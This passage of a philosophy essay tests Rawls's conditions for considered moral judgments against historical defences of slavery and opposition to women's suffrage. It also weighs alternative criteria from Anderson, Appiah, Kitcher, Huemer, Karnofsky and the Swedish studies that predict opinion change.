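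Rechnitzer and Schmidt also have doubts about their own reading. They ask whether the thought "I am being treated unfairly here" should have to pass any test before it counts in moral reflection. Nobody can know in advance whether it rests only on self-interest, and if it is mistaken, reflection can correct it only by examining it. This is part of their case for dropping the filter. It seems right for the enslaved woman's judgment, but dropping the filter also admits the planter's judgment and leaves it to be dealt with in reflection.

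### The cases side by side

The table covers the main judgments from this section and the two before it. "Yes" means the judgment met the condition. Direct and diffuse interest have separate columns, and an interest counts only if it favoured the judgment the person made. An entry is "doubtful" where the evidence is thin or conflicting. For example, Adams admitted to changing moods while he wrote, and Hopkins wrote during a national crisis.

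If only direct interest counts, Adams and Hopkins come closest among slavery's defenders to meeting all three conditions, but for each of them one condition is in doubt. Bradley and the women who signed the Appeal met the conditions more clearly, so the women's rights cases are stronger evidence against the conditions than the slavery cases.

| Judgment | Confident | Calm | No direct interest | No diffuse interest |
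|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Now held to be wrong** | | | | |
| Jefferson: Black people may be inferior | No | Yes | No | No |
| Calhoun: slavery is a positive good | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Ruffin: courts must uphold the master's power | Doubtful | Yes | No | No |
| Thornwell: masters may own a slave's labour | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Adams: leave slavery to the South | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
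| Hopkins: slavery is not a sin | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| Roman freedmen: slavery is acceptable | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | No |
| Bradley: women may not practise law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signatories of 1889: women should not vote for Parliament | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Holmes: the state may sterilise Carrie Buck | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| **Now held to be right** | | | | |
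| Henry: slavery cannot be justified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Garrison: slavery must end at once | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| Lydia: Mann had no right to beat her | Doubtful | No | No | No |

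## Would further reflection have corrected the errors?

Rawls never expected his conditions to exclude every error, and he relied on later reflection to correct the rest. So a defender of his method can grant that the judgments of Bradley and the women who signed the 1889 Appeal met the conditions, and still say that later reflection should have corrected them. This defence works only if reflection can overturn the judgments a person starts from.

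### A duty to kill at random

Kelly and McGrath doubt that it can. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) they imagine someone who judges that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Rawls's conditions concern how a person judges, so a judgment with almost any content can meet them. Someone could hold the judgment about killing calmly and confidently.
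2. A judgment can therefore meet the conditions with nothing in its favour.
3. After that, the method only tells people to make their judgments and principles agree. The person can do this by keeping the judgment about killing and giving up whatever conflicts with it.
4. So a person could follow the method without a single mistake and end up with an absurd morality.
5. To prevent this, people need a strong filter, which admits only judgments that already have some justification.

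The last step threatens the whole method because, if some starting judgments are more reasonable than others, something other than reflective equilibrium has to show which ones. Kelly and McGrath think the interesting work lies in identifying them. They argue that a biologist who begins with baseless assumptions about fruit flies will have to correct them if she applies the best scientific methods correctly. They see nothing in the search for equilibrium that would force a similar correction in ethics.

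They also compare the method with Bayesian reasoning, in which a person gives each claim a starting probability and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. On the most permissive version, people may start with any probabilities that are consistent with each other. The rule is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)*

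Suppose Ann thinks a claim is 100 times more likely to be true than false, and Ben thinks the reverse. They then learn five independent facts, each of which they consider ten times more likely if the claim is false. They now agree that the claim is probably false, Ann by 1,000 to one and Ben by ten million to one. But no evidence would have moved Ann if she had been completely certain at the start, and these five facts would not have moved her if she had thought them equally likely either way. People with odd enough starting beliefs may therefore never converge, however well they reason.

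Slaveholders often saw nothing in evidence that abolitionists found convincing. To an abolitionist, Frederick Douglass's speeches showed that Black people could reason as well as anyone. A slaveholder who believed that Black people were naturally inferior, but allowed for rare exceptions, could say that he had always expected to meet someone like Douglass occasionally, so the speeches would hardly weaken his belief.

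### What wide equilibrium asks for

Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that Kelly and McGrath treat the outcome of reflection as little more than a copy of the initial judgments. A position in wide equilibrium has to be at least as plausible as any relevant rival. Someone who believes in a duty to kill at random would need principles that cover many kinds of cases and draw support from background theories. He would have to explain why the duty seems absurd to everyone else and why they are wrong. He would also have to answer the arguments from human rights and the Golden Rule. Rechnitzer and Schmidt find it very hard to imagine even one argument for random killing whose premises all have some credibility of their own. They think the judgment is very unlikely to survive reflection, though they admit they cannot prove that it would not.

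They add that a strong filter could do harm by excluding claims that look absurd but turn out to be justified, as Heisenberg's uncertainty principle did. Following Knight, they complain that Kelly and McGrath never describe a realistic process of reflection that begins and ends with belief in the duty to kill.

Scanlon defends the method more modestly, holding that reaching an equilibrium supports a belief only as far as the person made good judgments along the way. This seems right, but it partly supports Kelly and McGrath's position, because people cannot tell from the agreement among their beliefs whether those judgments were good.

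The reply works for random killing because hardly anyone believes anything that supports it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt say they are relying on the moral commitments people actually have. People in Charleston in 1835 had different commitments. They heard many arguments for slavery and found the premises quite credible, especially those about the Bible. Defenders of slavery could also meet the demand for an explanation by saying that northerners recoiled from slavery because they had heard about its abuses and mistaken these for slavery itself.

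Other people's objections should have done the most to correct these errors. Rechnitzer and Schmidt require a person to consider the theories and judgments of anyone he regards as an equal or an expert on the subject. But slaveholders did not regard enslaved people as their equals in moral argument, and many regarded abolitionists as fanatics. A slaveholder could therefore have met this requirement without hearing from anyone his prejudice had taught him to disregard.

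A defender of the method can answer that such a man had not reached a *wide* equilibrium. This is surely true of most white southerners, who drove out critics of slavery or stopped their mail. But if the method protects only people who have weighed every serious objection, it protects very few, and people who have missed an objection usually don't know it. Rawls doubted that anyone could fully reach a wide equilibrium.

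Rechnitzer and Schmidt also accept the uncomfortable consequence that if a judgment like the one about killing did survive in an adequately wide equilibrium, it would be reasonable for that person to accept it. Others could reach a different equilibrium and act on theirs. By the same reasoning, some ministers might have been reasonable to believe in slavery, and abolitionists reasonable to fight them. That may be a defensible account of when a belief is justified, but enslaved people would have been no better off if the ministers' belief had been justified.

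### Two ministers from Beaufort

Richard Fuller and William Henry Brisbane, the planter who freed his slaves, both came from the Beaufort district of South Carolina. Both were Baptist ministers who owned slaves, and both argued with Francis Wayland, the Baptist president of Brown University in Rhode Island, who held that slavery violated the moral teaching of the Bible.

In 1835 Brisbane was editing a Baptist newspaper and attacking slavery's religious critics. Furman University's *Furman's Legacy of Slavery* recounts that he tried to refute Wayland, failed, and came to condemn slavery. He moved north and explained his change of mind to an audience in Cincinnati, in a speech preserved in the Wisconsin Historical Society's *A former slaveholder explains how he became an abolitionist, 1840*. Fuller debated Wayland in courteous letters, which the two men published together in 1845. Neither persuaded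 the other, and Straub (2025), in *Baptists Jeremiah Bell Jeter and the Blighting Withering Curse*, lists Fuller among the most outspoken Baptist defenders of slavery.

An invented case can show how two careful men with so much in common could end up so far apart. Suppose that a minister in 1835 starts from five premises:

1. The Bible permits slaveholding, so slaveholding is not always a sin.
2. People should treat others as they could reasonably wish to be treated in their place.
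3. It is wrong to break up families or to keep anyone from reading the Bible.
4. One adult may rule another only if the person ruled is better off for it.
5. The slaves would be worse off free than they are under a Christian master.

On reflection, the minister notices that his third premise conflicts with the slavery around him. Traders sell children away from their mothers, and South Carolina has just made it a crime to teach slaves to read. He can no longer approve of slavery as it is, and he can make his views consistent in two ways.

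The minister may decide that masters must reform slavery, as many southern clergymen did. Christianity Today's *An Uncertain Trumpet* describes a common belief among them that slavery was far more Christian than free labour, but that the South's version needed radical reform. Thornwell held free labour in contempt, yet according to his fellow clergyman Benjamin Morgan Palmer, he was drafting a plan for gradual emancipation in a last effort to keep the Union together. The minister may instead decide that the slaves should be free. The table shows what he does with each premise in either case.

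| Premise | Reformed slavery | Abolition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Bible permits slaveholding | Keeps it | Keeps it, but thinks the permission does not cover slavery in South Carolina |
| 2. The Golden Rule | Keeps it: in a slave's place he would want a kind master | Keeps it: in a slave's place he would want to be free |
| 3. Families and Bible reading | Keeps it, and wants laws to protect both | Keeps it, and thinks only freedom will secure both |
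| 4. Rule must benefit the ruled | Keeps it: slavery benefits slaves | Keeps it: slavery harms slaves |
| 5. Slaves would be worse off free | Keeps it | Rejects it |

The two positions differ only on the fifth premise. If the minister keeps it, the fourth premise permits slavery and the Golden Rule seems to require only kindness. If he rejects it, the fourth premise implies that every master in the state, including him, is acting wrongly.

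The premise about the Bible matters much less than the debates of the time suggest. If he dropped it and kept the fifth premise, he would lose one argument for slavery but gain none against it, so he could go on supporting reformed slavery. He could also become an abolitionist while still accepting the Bible premise, as long as he dropped the fifth, because even if slavery is "not always a sin", this slavery could be one.

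This result depends on how strongly he states the first premise. Richard Furman, an earlier leader of South Carolina's Baptists, said that the right to hold slaves "is clearly established in the Holy Scriptures, both by precept and example". A minister who believed in such a right regardless of its effects on slaves could not become an abolitionist without changing how he read the Bible. Wake Forest University's *Defending the Indefensible* attributes the difficulty of such a change to the way Furman and his allies tied slavery to the Bible's trustworthiness. They implied that if the Bible was wrong about slavery, it might also be wrong about salvation. Revising one judgment about slavery would then have endangered nearly everything else the minister believed. A demand for coherence makes people reluctant to give up a belief connected to so many others, even when the connections themselves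 are mistaken.

Coherence doesn't favour abolition under the milder first premise either. The minister can accept reformed slavery and keep all five premises, but to accept abolition he has to give up one. If he looks for the position that preserves most of what he already believes, he will choose reformed slavery. Any person or machine trying to work out what the minister would believe after thinking for longer would face the same choice.

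The minister could still have corrected his error by investigating the fifth premise, which is a claim about the world. But in 1835 he would have found misleading evidence nearby, such as Dew's prison statistics and the poverty of many free Black people in the South. Discriminatory laws helped to explain that poverty, but he would have had to think of this himself or listen to someone who knew it. He could also have found support in an argument Jorati describes, that emancipation should be delayed because slavery had left people unfit for freedom.

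Even if the minister gave up the fifth premise, he would oppose slavery only because it leaves people worse off, so a bad harvest among freed people could change his mind. Most people today would say that an adult has a right to run their own life even if they run it badly. None of his five premises includes this right, and he would not have arrived at it by reflecting on them.

### What the abolitionists' arguments achieved

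In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) argues that white abolitionists used the main methods of moral philosophy against slavery, but that these methods largely failed to correct the bias of its defenders.

Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God. Slavery's defenders accepted both principles but disputed how to apply them. Thornwell, for example, took the Golden Rule to mean that a master should treat his slaves as he would have a right to expect if he were a slave. On that reading, the rule regulates slavery without condemning it. A defender could add that a judge may sentence a thief even though he would not want to be sentenced if he were the thief.

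Abolitionists also asked white people to imagine changing places with the slaves. Anderson thinks these exercises failed for similar reasons. A listener who believed that Black people were different by nature could imagine being enslaved, feel horror, and conclude that slavery would be horrible for someone like him. To learn from the exercise, he already had to believe that enslaved people felt about slavery as he would.

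Anderson also finds that reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists. White people on both sides of the slavery debate shared many beliefs about authority, the Bible and race. A person who tried to make these beliefs fit together could end up either supporting or opposing slavery, as the invented minister illustrates.

On her account, people in power correct their moral biases when those they rule contest the arrangement and help decide what replaces it. She calls such contesting contentious politics, meaning collective action that disrupts the usual way of doing things. It changes the kind of conversation people have. A planter and a professor can discuss the slave as an absent third party. But when a fugitive stands on a platform and demands to know by what right anyone held him, he addresses his listeners directly, and they have to treat him as someone entitled to an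 answer.

In the Prindle Institute interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson connects this with her view of morality, in which what people owe each other depends on rules that everyone could accept. What other people can accept is partly a factual question, and she says philosophers are badly placed to answer it because they are few and "demographically pretty unrepresentative of humanity as a whole". The programme likens her approach to science, with "experiments in living" (a phrase that goes back to Mill) that test moral principles by trying them out.

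Emancipation was an experiment of this sort, and it bore directly on the minister's fifth premise. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, studies how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States worked out what free labour would mean after slavery ended. She concludes that by fighting over the terms, freed people won more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them, and partly corrected white people's racist beliefs.

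Even then, people had to agree on what would count as success. Many freed Jamaicans left the sugar estates to farm their own plots, and sugar exports fell. Planters and their allies in the American South took this as proof that emancipation had failed. For the farmers, working for themselves was much of the point of being free. The same facts could support or undermine the minister's fifth premise, depending on whether he judged the good of freed people by sugar production or by what they themselves said.

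Mill had made a similar argument about women. He wrote in *The Subjection of Women* that "what is now called the nature of women is an eminently artificial thing," because nobody had seen women live except under men's control. A man in 1869 could not have learned from honest reflection alone what women would do with the vote. Even once the evidence existed, it could take a long time to persuade people. When Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in 1959, women in New Zealand had been voting for 66 years.

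### How far does Anderson's evidence go?

The most obvious objection to Anderson's study is that it rests mainly on one country's history. Slavery ended differently in the British colonies, where Parliament abolished it under pressure from mass petitions. Most signers had never met a slave. The political scientist Neta Crawford argues in *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002) that ethical arguments helped end slavery and, later, colonial rule. Anderson's lecture on free labour covers Haiti and Jamaica, but mostly after emancipation, so it doesn't settle how far argument brought emancipation about.

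But Britain's example partly supports her. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans revolted, and the colonists' violence in suppressing them shocked many people in Britain. Parliament passed the abolition act less than two years later. Petitioners and rebels both contributed, and I doubt any historian could measure their shares exactly.

Another objection is that Anderson's claim rules out progress for groups that cannot protest. If moral progress depends on the victims' own resistance, there can be none for animals, infants and future generations. But Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, so the claim cannot hold for all moral progress. A supporter could reply that people have kept most of their uses of animals, which is roughly what one would expect for a group that cannot speak for itself. Anderson's claim is more plausible as an account of what usually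 happens when a powerful group rules a weaker one that can protest.

Some critics also think Anderson undervalues argument itself. People can organise and disrupt whatever they believe. White southerners did so when they left the Union, and opponents of women's suffrage had their own leagues and newspapers. The critics say that the stronger side can win such a contest whether or not it is right, while a good argument helps truth more than falsehood. The history of slavery gives this view only modest support. Brisbane changed his mind without being forced to, because he could not answer Wayland's arguments. But Fuller replied to Wayland at length and kept his view, and defenders of slavery as a whole became more confident after opponents attacked it.

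Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how people can know that they learned something when they turned against slavery, without assuming that their present beliefs are correct. She does not claim that the stronger side is right, and she sees that it is hard to say why abolition was more than a victory. She looks for the answer in the lessons people drew from abolition and emancipation. The minister's case suggests how this might work. He would have accepted in advance that freed people's lives were relevant to his fifth premise. If he then saw them and changed his mind, he learned something by his own standard. A man who freed his slaves only because an army had arrived learned nothing about whether slavery was just. Anderson's study mainly concerns what changed minds, so whether hearing from affected people can serve as a general criterion for good judgments is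 a further question.

### Would a better Aristotle have condemned slavery?

Perhaps the fault lay in the people who reflected. Some philosophers, including Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, have proposed moral enhancement, using drugs or other biomedical means to make people more altruistic or less biased. In *Would Aristotle Have Seen the Wrongness of Slavery*, Nigel Pleasants (2018) asks what such a treatment would have done for Aristotle.

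Pleasants's argument implies that further reflection would have done little. He thinks that biomedical moral improvement and traditional methods such as education both rest on the mistaken assumption that social wrongs persist because individuals have defective minds or characters. He quotes the historian Thomas Haskell, who says that before the eighteenth century "practically no one, no matter how compassionate or scrupulous," thought slavery an intolerable evil. If compassionate people in every century accepted slavery, more compassion was unlikely to end it, though it might have led Aristotle to treat slaves more kindly. Pleasants also denies that people who now condemn racism and sexism have better moral capacities than their ancestors had.

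This criticism applies to Rawls's conditions too. If Pleasants is right, even someone who met those conditions would usually have accepted an institution that everyone around them treated as part of life.

Aristotle gives a clue to what might have changed his view when he remarks in the *Politics* that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves. He means this to show how far-fetched a world without slaves would be. The English philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Pleasants cites, thought most Greeks considered slavery necessary and so hardly asked whether it was just. Someone who cannot picture a society without slaves has little reason to ask whether they should be free, however long or kindly he reflects.

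Haskell's "practically no one" allows for exceptions, and those exceptions count against the strongest version of this view. Around 380, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, preached that nobody could own a being made in the image of God. He had no eighteenth-century economy in which to see an alternative, and he argued from premises that other Christians shared. So a person could reach this conclusion by reflection. But slavery continued in the Christian world for well over a thousand years after his sermon, and most Christians who read the same Bible did not draw his conclusion.

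The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that people who profit from a wrong are motivated not to notice it, so they are to blame for their ignorance. Pleasants replies that their society causes much of this ignorance, which is therefore often genuine and partly excusable. If he is right, a person can miss a grave wrong without suppressing any doubts, and searching their conscience more thoroughly might not help.

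### Was abolition bound to come?

If reflection reliably corrected errors about slavery, abolition should have become likely wherever people had the leisure to think. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was much less certain than that. The podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours summarises him as saying that the best research suggests abolition was not inevitable, although it now feels that way, and that people's values are more fragile than they seem.

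The podcast discussed this question with the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who studies how the British antislavery movement began. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown writes that many people in Britain disliked slavery for decades before anyone organised against it. He attributes much of the change to the American Revolution. When the colonists called themselves champions of liberty, their British critics pointed to their slaves, and the colonists blamed Britain for the slave trade. Slavery became a test of each side's virtue, and after Britain lost the war, it could recover its moral standing by opposing the slave trade. Brown thinks that without the war, a campaign might have come much later or been weaker.

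Others think deeper causes would have ended slavery anyway. The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once its sugar colonies had lost their economic importance. The heavy cost that Britain accepted counts against this account. Resistance by enslaved people is a more promising explanation. They ran away and rebelled wherever there was slavery, and in Haiti they overthrew it themselves. But enslaved people had also rebelled in ancient Rome, and slavery continued there after the revolts.

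The spread of abolition to nearly every country is weaker evidence that it was inevitable than it may seem, because the countries did not decide independently. Britain used its navy and treaties to press other governments to stop the slave trade. If the British campaign depended on an accident, much of what followed from it did too. Estimates of how likely abolition was remain guesses, but MacAskill's claim requires only a substantial chance that slavery would have lasted much longer. Davis's view that the Confederacy could have won its war makes that easy to believe.

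Brown also distinguishes the judgment that slavery was wrong from the movement that ended it. Many Britons had reached that judgment by 1770. They had done what Rawls's method requires on this point, but like Patrick Henry in Virginia, they went on living with slavery because they thought nothing could be done about it or that it was not their business. When campaigners founded a national committee against the slave trade in 1787, most of the people they needed to persuade already agreed with them that the trade was wrong. The campaigners had to convince them that it could be stopped.

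## Do other criteria do better on the same cases?

Many defences of slavery survived reflection, and Rawls's conditions did not reliably exclude them beforehand. Philosophers and other writers have proposed different ways to sort good moral judgments from bad ones. The five proposals below can be tested on slavery and women's rights, as long as a person living at the time could have used them. A rule that works only for someone who already knows that slavery was wrong would not help us find errors today.

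### Removing judgments that rest on factual error

Knight holds that a judgment cannot count as considered if it rests on an empirical error or faulty reasoning. Many defences of slavery fail this requirement because they relied on the false claim that Black people were naturally less able to reason.

The rule works best on claims that people can check. In 1873 Edward Clarke, who had taught at Harvard's medical school, argued that hard study damaged young women's health and could leave them infertile. An association of women graduates surveyed about 700 college-educated women and reported in 1885 that their health had not suffered. After that, anyone who opposed women's colleges because of Clarke's theory had good reason to stop.

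But people can apply the rule only to errors they have discovered, and official evidence sometimes misled them. The United States census of 1840 seemed to show that free Black people in the North were about ten times as likely to be insane as Black people in the South. Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts doctor, found that the census listed insane Black residents in towns where no Black people lived. Calhoun, by then secretary of state, still used the figures in 1844 to argue that freedom harmed Black people. A conscientious reader who knew the census but not Jarvis's work would have gone on believing the false figures.

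Predictions are harder to check than statistics. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Tam retells Anderson's example of the French philosopher Condorcet, who accepted that slavery violated universal human rights but wanted to end it gradually. He imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge on their former owners, and that the plantation economy would collapse. He also imagined that the masters, whose violence he knew about, could teach slaves to use freedom responsibly. Nobody could have proved his forecast false when he made it.

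The rule can also remove right judgments that people hold for bad reasons. Some British opponents of slavery expected free workers to grow sugar more cheaply than slaves did. Jamaica's sugar exports fell after emancipation, so a person who opposed slavery only on this ground would have had to drop the judgment. But Justice Bradley could have kept his judgment about women, because he had already said that exceptional women made no difference to it.

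### Appiah's warning signs

In *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, a 2010 *Washington Post* essay, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah suggests three signs that later generations may find a practice shameful. People have already heard the arguments against it. Its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity and offer no moral argument for it. Its supporters avoid facts that might force them to see what they are taking part in.

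Slavery in Virginia in the 1770s fits this description well. Patrick Henry knew the arguments against it and offered only convenience as an excuse. By 1837 the fit was worse in one respect, because Calhoun was offering moral arguments for slavery, as Thornwell later did. Southerners had also stopped abolitionist mail and Congress was setting petitions aside, which are clear cases of avoiding the facts. But a person who waited for all three signs would have been more suspicious of slavery in the 1770s, when Virginians were apologising for it, than after Southerners began to praise it.

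For women's suffrage in 1889, two of the signs are easy to find. Mill's book was twenty years old, and opponents of suffrage regularly appealed to nature and custom. It is harder to show that opponents avoided the facts, since most men lived with women, and the women who signed the Appeal knew more about women's lives than the male voters did. But Mill thought husbands learned less than they supposed, because a wife who depended on her husband had reason not to be frank with him.

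The main problem with the signs is that people can find them in almost any practice they already dislike. GOOD's *What's the Present-Day Equivalent of Slavery?* collects replies to Appiah's question. Ezra Klein and Matthew Yglesias chose meat production. Ross Douthat chose abortion and thought it fit Appiah's signs neatly, because the arguments against it are well known and its defenders often say that women's equality depends on it. A supporter of abortion rights could answer that abortion bans fit too, since their defenders often appeal to tradition and may not look closely at what happens to women who cannot get an abortion. If a practice and a ban on it both show the signs, we can't use them to tell which is the mistake. They are more useful for deciding which practices to investigate.

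### Including the people affected

Anderson's account of how powerful people come to see their moral errors also suggests a standard for moral judgments. As Tam describes it, people without power must take part as equals and be able to press claims that the powerful "cannot ignore or dismiss but must address in their own terms". The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposes a related standard in *Moral Progress* (2021). He imagines a conversation in which representatives of everyone affected use the best available information to look for an outcome they can all live with. By either standard, a judgment about slavery deserves little trust if slaves had no part in making it.

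A Virginian could have applied this rule in the winter of 1831–32 without knowing any later history. The census of 1830 had counted about 470,000 slaves among the state's 1.2 million people, and none of them could speak when the legislature debated slavery. Their participation might have changed the ideas under debate as well as the vote. Tam reports Anderson's finding that white abolitionists tended to describe slavery as a matter of cruelty and poverty, and to offer slaves sympathy and protection, while Black abolitionists demanded full political and legal rights. Reflecting on his own premises could not have led the invented minister of 1835 to the idea of a right to run one's own life.

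The rule helps less with women's rights. When pollsters asked American women about working wives and a woman president, most gave the same answer as men. Anderson could reply that answering a pollster differs from taking part in a dispute. A woman who had joined a movement and heard about other women's lives might have changed her mind, as Beatrice Webb eventually did. Kitcher could add that the women polled lacked information. These replies are reasonable, but they make the rule harder to use. Someone in 1936 would have had to guess what women would say after a conversation that had not happened, and the guess would probably have reflected his own opinion.

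Tam raises a different objection, about the campaign that led Parliament to ban the slave trade in 1807. Anderson treats the campaign as support for her view, but the slaves in the colonies did not take part in it directly or as equals. White Britons founded its main society, signed most of the petitions and organised the boycotts of sugar and rum. Like the historian Brown, Tam thinks that many of them already knew slavery was wrong and acted for the sake of national honour. If so, people can reach the right judgment without the participation Anderson asks for. A strict version of the rule would have excluded the petitioners' judgments, but the rule may still be a good filter, since a useful filter can exclude some right judgments.

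A slaveholder in 1832 could also have rejected the rule itself. Accepting it meant accepting that slaves were entitled to an equal say, and the case for slavery rested in large part on denying that.

### Reasoning from a few general principles

Michael Huemer, who believes that values have been converging on the truth, argues in *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008) that culture, evolution and emotion distort many of people's moral intuitions. He puts more trust in certain abstract ones, such as the principle that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. In his blog post *Future-Proof Ethics* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looks for moral views that would not embarrass their holders after further moral progress. He suggests applying a few basic principles consistently instead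 of trusting a separate intuition about each case.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt give a reason to expect this to help. A principle that has to cover a wide range of cases makes it harder to keep an isolated judgment that nothing else supports. An American in 1800 who believed that everyone had a right to liberty had to explain why Africans were an exception, and the more generally he stated the principle, the odder the exception looked. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who tried to derive all of morality from the principle of the greatest happiness, has an unusually good record by present standards. He criticised slavery, thought that animal suffering mattered, and around 1785 wrote, but did not publish, an essay against punishing sex between men.

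But people have to choose the principles, and Aristotle chose a bad one. His premise about ruling and obeying parts is nearly as general as a principle can be, and he used it to defend both slavery and the rule of men over women. Huemer's abstract constraints would not have ruled out his view, because someone can rank outcomes consistently and still rank slavery above freedom.

A good principle can also lead to a bad conclusion when someone combines it with a false belief. James Mill, a follower of Bentham, argued in 1820 that a government serves only the people who can hold it to account. This seems to imply that women should vote, but he thought they could safely be left out because their fathers and husbands shared their interests. The philosopher William Thompson, working with the feminist writer Anna Wheeler, answered him with a book in 1825. James Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, started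 from much the same principle and wrote *The Subjection of Women*. Father and son differed largely over whether men could be relied on to look after women's interests.

### Letting every judgment in

Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop Rawls's filter and require only that a person accept a judgment at least as a working hypothesis. The person would still consider self-interest, strong emotion and doubt, but only when weighing the judgment against others. Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue that any filter itself needs justification, and that people can justify it only through reflection that does not already use it. They also quote the philosopher Sem de Maagt, who points out that when most people thought homosexuality was a sin, a person who disagreed may well have been hesitant. They allow that a filter might save effort when time is short.

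Knight agrees with them only in part. He drops the confidence condition but still excludes judgments that rest on factual error or self-interest. He also requires people, when they reflect, to look for experiences that offset the biases of their upbringing. He suggests that a white middle-class man might learn something from a film about the daily lives of Black working-class women. A planter in 1845 could have read Frederick Douglass's autobiography, published that year. A woman about to sign the Appeal in 1889 could have talked to women who had no husband or father to support them.

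Dropping the filter readmits the enslaved woman's conviction and the young Southerner's unease along with Calhoun's certainty. It doesn't change the odds that an admitted judgment is right, so reflection alone has to separate the right judgments from the wrong ones.

The proposal also helps the planter less than it may seem to, because he starts from all of his own judgments, and the enslaved woman's are not among them. Dropping the filter means she doesn't have to discard her own evidence, but the planter still hears that evidence only if he seeks it out, as Knight would require, or if someone makes him listen. Rechnitzer and Schmidt do not claim that a person who follows their method will reach the truth.

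### Predicting which opinions will spread

Karnofsky hopes for an ethics that will not embarrass us later. If we could predict which moral opinions will gain ground, we could try to reach it sooner by adopting them now. A group of researchers in Sweden has shown that such predictions are partly possible.

Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes a 2019 study, the first large one by Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson. They compared a mathematical model with more than 40 years of opinion data on 74 issues. Opinions gained ground when people could defend them with arguments about harm and fairness, and they changed faster the more closely they were connected to those arguments. Support for gay rights grew quickly because the arguments against them relied on authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia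 moved more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

The model assumes that nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity move conservatives but not liberals. To find out which side of an issue this favours, the researchers ask people a moral question, such as whether they support the death penalty for murder. People then tick which arguments on a general list could justify each side. For each widely accepted argument, the researchers take the share of people who ticked it for an opinion and subtract the share who ticked it for the opposing side. The average difference is the opinion's *argument advantage*, which ranges from –1 to 1.

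Suppose that half of all liberals and half of all conservatives accept some practice, and that acceptance has an argument advantage of 0.5. Each person hears one argument from someone chosen at random, and a relevant argument changes the mind of one opponent in five. Of 1,000 liberals, 250 reject the practice and hear a case for it, and 50 of them switch. Another 250 accept the practice and hear a case against it, but the advantage halves their chance of switching, so only 25 do. Acceptance among liberals rises by 25. Among 1,000 conservatives, 50 switch in each direction and nothing changes at first. But conservatives now hear slightly more arguments for acceptance than against it, so they begin to follow:

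*change among conservatives = rate of persuasion × share of liberals in the population × (acceptance among liberals − acceptance among conservatives)*

Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested the assumption behind this in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* by giving 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative.

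A forecast is a harder test than an explanation of past trends. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published predictions for 102 opinions in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, before the results of the next national survey came out. The survey covered 60 of them, and the predicted direction was right for 68 per cent of those, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions explained only 13 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved. The pandemic had forced the survey online, where far fewer people responded, and the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol had probably shifted some opinions suddenly. Without 14 items connected to those events, the success rate was 76 per cent, but the researchers had not planned this exclusion in advance.

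The widest study so far, *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025), used surveys covering 33 issues in 94 societies. Argument advantage had a correlation of 0.63 with the rate of change, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. An advantage in arguments about loyalty, authority and purity had a correlation of –0.65, so opinions that relied on those arguments tended to lose ground.

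These studies predict how opinion will change, but they do not show that the opinions gaining ground are correct. Two exceptions to the pattern illustrate this. Arguments about harm and fairness favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for doing so fell. The same arguments count against parents beating their children, yet across 35 countries the view that this can be justified became slightly more common. Hardly anyone would conclude that beating children had become less wrong. To infer that an opinion is right from the prediction that it will spread, a person has to assume that harm, fairness and liberty are the considerations that matter most. Many people accept that assumption, but surveys cannot establish it.

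It is also unclear what the method would have predicted about slavery. Strimling and colleagues measured argument advantages by surveying present-day people in Greece and the United States. Had they surveyed Charleston in 1837, many respondents would probably have agreed with Calhoun that slavery protected the old and the sick, which is an argument about harm. Strimling also says in Nautilus' *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective?* that good arguments shift opinion only if people are discussing the question. Much of the South was preventing discussion of slavery.

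### Rules that fit the cases too well

Anyone who proposes a criterion today already knows the accepted answers about slavery and women's suffrage, and can keep adjusting the criterion until it gives those answers. If a worthless rule has an even chance of being right on each question, one such rule in four will get both right by luck. Someone who tries twenty can expect about five to succeed, and has a 99.7 per cent chance of finding at least one. Getting both right by luck is even more likely in practice, because the two cases are not independent. Defenders of slavery and opponents of women's suffrage both said that nature had made one group fit to rule and that the other benefited from its protection.

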